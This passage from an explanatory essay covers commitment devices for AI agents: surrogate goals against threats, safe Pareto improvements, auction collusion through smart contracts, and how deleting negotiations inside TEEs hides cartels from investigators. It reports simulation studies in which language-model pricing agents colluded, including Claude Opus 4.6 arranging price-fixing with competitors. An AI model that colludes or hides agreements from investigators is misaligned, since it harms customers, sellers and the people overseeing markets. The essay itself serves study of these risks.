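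The last assumption is the hardest to guarantee because each company still knows the real stakes. The companies could reduce the problem by fixing their agents' bargaining strategies before they agree on the temporary contract, provided they choose those strategies without expecting the contract.

A surrogate goal applies the same idea to threats. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed it in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the term in a 2017 blog post. *Side Contract Commitment Attacks on Blockchains* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) cites ransomware as a familiar attack based on commitment. Suppose a ransomware attacker threatens to delete files worth $100,000 unless a company pays $30,000. The company could have instructed its agent in advance to respond to a threat against one worthless file exactly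 as it would to a threat against the valuable ones. The attacker is then just as likely to get paid if it threatens the worthless file, and the company loses nothing of value if the agent refuses to pay. But the attacker needs some reason to choose that target, such as a lighter punishment if caught.

Verifying another agent's instructions may be impossible, so *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies commitments that the other side can check afterwards by watching what happens. For example, the companies could commit to carry out a particular real outcome for each pair of announcements their agents might make, and the agents would then play a game that consists only of making those announcements. Determining whether such commitments can improve the outcome is computationally easy in some cases and hard in others.

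DiGiovanni (2026), in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, argues that safe Pareto improvements are unusually robust because they can make conflict less damaging without shifting bargaining power or requiring agreement about fairness. Agents may still fail to adopt them, because an AI system or its developers might already have made an incompatible commitment. For instance, a developer that permanently forbids its agent to change its goals may also prevent the agent from adopting a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning*, describes how to test language models for behaviour and reasoning that would rule out such improvements.

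### Agreements that harm outsiders

The payoffs in the original sensor deal could also describe two rival suppliers. Each cooperates by keeping its price high and defects by undercutting the other. Whatever the two gain by cooperating comes from their customers. Customers normally benefit from each supplier's temptation to undercut the other, but a commitment device removes that temptation. The conditional disclosure described earlier can also remove the temptation for colluding bidders in an auction to cheat each other.

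*Stackelberg Attacks on Auctions and Blockchain Transaction Fee Mechanisms* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) shows how one bidder could organise such a scheme with a smart contract. Suppose two identical items are for sale to three bidders, who value an item at $6, $8 and $10. Winners pay what they bid. Normally, the two higher bidders each offer just over $6, so the seller receives about $12.

Suppose the $10 bidder deploys a contract that bids almost nothing if the other two bind themselves to bid even less, and otherwise makes its usual bid of just over $6. If the others agree, the $10 bidder is sure to get one item and the other two have an equal chance at the second.

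| | Normal auction | With the contract |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $6 bidder's gain | $0 | $3 on average |
| $8 bidder's gain | $2 | $4 on average |
| $10 bidder's gain | $4 | $10 |
| Seller's revenue | $12 | Almost nothing |

All three bidders gain, so a threat to return to normal bidding is enough. The total value falls from $18 to an average of $17, because the $6 bidder sometimes gets an item instead of the $8 bidder.

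The scheme fails if the middle bidder values an item at more than twice what the lowest bidder does, because the middle bidder would then prefer the normal auction. In larger auctions, the leader can win over such bidders by promising them free items. If values are spread evenly over a range, the conditions for the attack almost always hold in large auctions with up to about 53% more bidders than items. This result is theoretical and assumes that bidders know one another's values.

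Language-model agents can also collude without a commitment device. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer found in 2024 that pricing agents based on language models reached prices above the competitive level without being told to collude, and that small changes to their prompts affected how high prices went. In a 2025 study of simulated auctions, Kushal Agrawal and colleagues found that language-model sellers colluded more when they could message each other, and that some models colluded more than others. Andon Labs reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6, told to make as much money as possible in a simulated vending-machine business, arranged to fix prices with its competitors. These were all simulations, so they show that models can collude but not how often they do so in real markets.

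Confidential negotiation makes collusion harder to prove. Charging the same high price as a competitor is usually legal unless the firms agreed to do it, so investigators look for messages between them and offer leniency to cartel members who confess. If the agents negotiate inside a TEE that deletes the conversation, investigators have no messages to find, and a firm that confesses has less evidence to hand over. Suppose a cartel earns each member $4 million and a conviction costs each $20 million. If the chance of conviction is 30%, the expected penalty is $6 million and each member expects to lose money. If secrecy cuts that chance to 10%, the expected penalty falls to $2 million and the cartel becomes profitable.

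Some collusive contracts are easier to detect because the parties they are meant to influence must be able to read them. If the bidders' contract is on a public blockchain, the seller can read it too and respond by setting a minimum price. If the contract is inside a TEE, the seller can't read it and so gets no warning.

A marketplace could require sellers to prove by remote attestation that their pricing programs accept no messages from competitors, though programs can also learn to keep prices high by watching one another's prices. It could also keep encrypted records of private negotiations and divide the key among several organisations, so that investigators would need a court order to open them. But such records would conflict with the NDAI arrangement, in which an inventor relies on the TEE to delete everything if the deal fails.
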